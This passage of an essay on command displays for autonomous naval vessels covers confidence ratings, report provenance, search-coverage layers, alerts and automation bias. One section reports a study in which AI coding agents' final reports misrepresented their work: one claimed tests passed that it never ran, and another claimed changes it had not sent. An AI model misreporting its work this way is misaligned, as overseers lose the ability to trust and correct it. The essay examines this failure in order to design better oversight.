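If the software gives a confidence rating with each label, the commander can spend more time on the doubtful ones. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiment by giving about half the students a rating with each recommendation. The students had learned in training that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%.

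| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | 60% | 90% |
| Students accepted correct advice | 87% | 91% |
| Students rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |

The students took longer over advice with lower confidence ratings and rejected more of it, whether it was right or wrong. But they became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and overall did no better than students who saw no ratings. The ratings also didn't lead them to make better use of the detailed display.

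Even the lower-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who couldn't check it should still have accepted it. The ratings could therefore help only by leading students to check the advice more effectively, and they didn't. In a 2006 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident a system was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, but many of them disagreed with all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

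Stating the reason for a doubt may help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which the display gave such reasons, for instance that it was unclear how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Alongside high transparency, this information could make people more likely to accept correct advice. Commanders can also use a specific reason to decide what to check. If the display reads "Label uncertain because of spray on the lens", the commander has a reason to look at the boat from another vessel, whereas "62%" doesn't show what caused the doubt.

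A number on the display is dangerous if commanders can mistake it for the one they need. For example, the software might report a "62% match" with an attack craft, which measures how closely the image resembles the attack craft the software learned from. At dusk, only about 3.5% of flagged boats are hostile. Under the assumptions used earlier, firing is justified when the probability that a boat is hostile exceeds 50%, so a commander who mistook the match for that probability could fire on a boat that is almost certainly harmless.

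The confidence ratings in the experiment were also accurate by design. A navy would have to test whether the labels its software gives boats with 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten, including at dusk.

### Where a report came from

Provenance can prevent the commander from counting the same evidence twice. Software could give every video an identifier and attach that identifier to each report based on the video. If the middle vessel's software and the intelligence cell ashore both flagged the boat from the same footage, the display would show "2 reports, 1 video". In daylight, the commander would then leave the probability at 27% instead of raising it to 87%.

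The identifier would not reveal every shared error. Two vessels may film a boat separately, but their reports may contain the same error because they run the same software. The record should therefore include the software version, the name of anyone who changed or confirmed a label, and what that person looked at. An intelligence unit that has to protect its source could still pass on the identifier, so the commander would know that two reports overlap without learning where either came from.

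More information about a report's history doesn't automatically make people better at finding mistakes in it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes three user studies, published the same year by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people checked the work of AI agents. Basic records of the agents' actions were cumbersome to check. An interface designed to expose errors helped, but it raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A commander who reads a symbol's full history might similarly feel surer about it without noticing an error.

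Putting the history behind a click would keep the map clear, but people may not open it when they need it most. In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to see the detailed display. Students opened it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it loaded without delay. About one in six students in the first experiment and almost one in four in the second never opened it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

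The students opened the detailed display more often when a mission looked difficult. The first experiment also varied the stakes, but the students opened the display about as often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus as when it would cost them less. The stakes were small, so a commander might behave differently with lives at risk. Still, a navy shouldn't assume that people will check where a report came from just because the decision is serious. The display could show the report's origin automatically when the commander selects a boarding or an attack.

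### Where nobody looked, and when

A coverage layer would show which water the cameras have searched and which they have not. To draw it, software needs each vessel's position, the direction and zoom of its camera, and how far away that camera can detect a small boat in the current weather. The software can then shade each stretch of water on the chart by how long ago a camera last searched it.

How a display marks missing information matters. In the Western Australian task, when the Recommender overlooked a condition, the detailed display omitted that condition's symbol from the bar chart, so participants had to notice its absence. The pooled results show no improvement in rejecting wrong advice, possibly because people seldom noticed missing symbols. That explanation is uncertain, because the Recommender also miscalculated some conditions that it did display. Even so, a designer would be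 wise to cover unseen water with hatching instead of leaving it blank.

The layer could also mislead people into treating all searched water as safe. If spray and poor light make the detector miss half of all hostile boats, an unflagged boat has about a 1.1% chance of being hostile, compared with 2% for a boat that no camera has seen. The shading should therefore reflect both where a camera pointed and how well it could detect boats. The layer should also show what the software was looking for. The navy would have to guard this layer closely, because an enemy who obtained it could send boats through the gaps.

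Software can show how far a boat may have moved by drawing a ring around its last known position, with a radius equal to the boat's top speed multiplied by the time since the camera last saw it. For a 30-knot boat, the ring encloses about 2.7 square kilometres after one minute and 24 after three. Because the area grows with the square of the time, a short delay can make a position almost useless for sending a boarding team.

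Other parts of a report age more slowly. A small open boat will still be a small open boat in an hour, but its crew may have stopped fishing. If the radar updated the boat's position ten seconds ago but the video behind the label is twenty minutes old, showing only "10 seconds" on the symbol makes the whole report look fresh. The display should show the age of the position and the age of the video separately.

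### Alerts that direct attention

A flashing symbol or a circle around an object can help a busy person find it among dozens of others, but it can also make them overlook something else. In a 1999 experiment by Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull, people searched a simulated landscape for hidden targets. Cues on a display helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Sometimes cues are no net help even in finding the objects they mark, as with the sonar searchers.

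Whether alerts do more good than harm depends partly on the enemy. Suppose a watch officer without alerts notices 12 of 20 hostile boats. With alerts, the officer notices 95% of the boats that the software flags but only 20% of those it doesn't. If the software flags 18 of the 20, the officer notices about 17.5 on average, up from 12. Now suppose the enemy learns which boats the software overlooks and sends more of them, so the software flags only 5 of the next 20. The officer then notices about 7.8 on average, fewer than without alerts.

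Alerts can at least indicate how urgent they are. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which three-grade alarms produced better results than two-grade alarms. With a middle grade, the frigate's display could prompt operators to look at a boat without implying that it is an attacker. But finer grades don't always help. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, and a graded estimate from the software did not improve their use of its advice.

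A display could also help keep its alerts from drawing the watch officer's attention away from other areas. It might remind the officer every few minutes to look at a stretch of water that has had no alerts, or occasionally show a training clip of an unflagged hostile boat and clearly identify it as a test afterwards. Both would take time from the real alerts, so the navy would need to measure whether officers found more hostile boats overall.

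### When a machine summarises its own mission

A vessel that patrols alone for a month produces far more data than a commander can read. Language models can turn this data into a short mission report, but then the machine also writes much of the evidence used to judge it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied this problem in software agents, which write and test code for human developers. Their study, published in September 2026, compared each agent's plan, its automatically logged actions and its final report across 5,851 real sessions.

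The final reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agents' actions. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored only about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports were almost as incomplete in sessions where developers kept the agent's code unchanged as in sessions where they later altered it, so an incomplete report was only a weak sign that something had gone wrong.

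The 9.4% sounds worse than it is. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matched each claim to no more than one action. Four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions, even if one of them accurately summarised twenty. Any useful summary leaves out most actions, such as routine turns of the rudder, but a commander does need to know if the vessel skipped the northern entrance.

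Some individual examples are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed it had never run any. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server when it had only checked their status. The researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand and found support for 36. They had not chosen the claims to represent all reports, so this isn't an overall error rate.

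Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more closely their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan. When agents depart from the plan, that limit no longer holds, and scores can rise even if the reports are written no differently. A comparison with reports from unrelated sessions would show how much of the pattern comes from the reports themselves.

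The study covered only coding agents, most using the same software, and no military platforms. A vessel that fills in a standard form from its navigation log may have none of these problems, but the findings are a reason to test vessels that use a language model to write their reports. Suppose such a vessel planned to patrol all three parts of the strait but turned back from the north because of the swell. A report of "Patrol complete, no contacts" could reassure a commander about water the vessel never entered.

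Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing people the plan and the log beside the report, and marking any claimed result that no logged action could have verified. For the vessel, "no contacts" would appear next to the coverage record, "northern entrance searched for 4 of 20 planned minutes". The commander could still read a short summary, but would not depend on the vessel's report for the key fact, which is how long it searched the northern entrance.

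### Displays for spacecraft, ships and commanders

Designers have begun to apply these ideas, though many of their designs go further than the evidence supports. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype for supervising satellites that steer themselves. A neural network proposes movements, and a separate safety system blocks or changes any that would break a limit, such as a minimum distance from another spacecraft. Operators can set the limits, rank them by priority and compare predicted paths before choosing one.

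The interface's most relevant feature for the strait is a timeline that shows when the safety system stepped in and why. The frigate's commander could use a similar timeline to see how often a vessel had come too close to other boats, which a record of correct labels doesn't show. Hobbs and colleagues intend the interface to improve operators' awareness and calibrate their trust. But their results concern the control and safety software, and they left studies with operators for later, so the results don't yet show whether the timeline helps anyone.

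For autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues suggest displays that show collision risk on the chart and identify which navigation rule the software is applying. An operator who disagrees with the software could then see whether it had miscalculated the other ship's course or applied the wrong rule. They also propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains, and when, to avoid overloading the operator.

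Under this proposal the software would choose the level of detail, so students' failure to benefit from choosing their own doesn't count against it. But software that shows a tired operator less detail may hide the one that would have exposed a mistake. It could also leave the operator and the commander looking at different information during a telephone call, without either of them knowing.

Madison and colleagues describe a notional display for commanders called OpsVision, which would combine maps and data in a three-dimensional space. It would have one mode for individual work and another for meetings, and would present complex information as a story. That could help a commander absorb a report quickly, but weak pieces of evidence can also seem convincing when joined into a story. The drone crew in Uruzgan, for example, had a coherent story about a convoy of fighters. A display that presents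 information as a story should also keep the observations that don't fit it in view.

Low demand may be another obstacle, since military players in the NATO wargame ranked transparency near the bottom of their priorities. A navy that buys what its officers ask for could end up with vessels that run for weeks but appear on command displays as symbols with no explanation.

### One symbol redrawn

The commander's original symbol for the boat showed its position and the word "suspect". Suppose it is now dusk, the camera last recorded the boat 40 seconds ago, and the intelligence cell has sent its own warning based on the same video. A redrawn symbol could show the following.

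| What the commander needs to know | What appears on the display |
|---|---|
| Observation | "Small open boat, no identification" |
| Source and judgement | "Middle vessel, camera. Software: possible attack craft. Operator: probably handling nets" |
| Age | "40 seconds", with a ring about 600 metres in radius |
| Confidence | "At dusk, about 1 in 28 boats with this alert is hostile" |
| Coverage | Hatching over the northern entrance: "not searched for 25 minutes" |
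| Shared origin | A line to the intelligence cell's warning: "2 reports, 1 video" |

The display no longer uses the word "suspect", because it presented a guess about the crew's intent as if it were visible on camera. The operator's assessment appears beside the software's, so the commander can see that they differ. With the costs used earlier, a 1-in-28 chance justifies sending a camera but not a boarding team. The hatching also gives the commander a reason to send the helicopter north.

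The confidence figure is the least dependable part of the new symbol. It is based on the assumption that 2% of the boats in the strait are hostile. If an attack is under way and the true share is 10%, the same alert at dusk means about a 1-in-6 chance that a boat is hostile, which would justify boarding. The display should therefore show the assumed share and let the commander change it. The figure is also based only on the software's alert and does not yet account for the operator's opinion about the nets.

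All this takes up space on the display. Hatching is one layer across the whole chart, but the other five rows apply to individual boats. If the suspect boat and the thirty fishing boats around it each had all five, the display would gain 155 rings, lines and pieces of text in one small area. Three minutes after the last sighting, each ring would be more than five kilometres across and would probably cover most of the fleet.

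The frigate's display could instead keep only the short description and the age beside each boat, 62 items in total, and show the rest for one boat at a time. The full details would open automatically when the commander chose to board, block or fire. But the details of any boat the commander never selected would stay hidden, so an attacker that the software had labelled as a fishing boat would still look like the thirty others.
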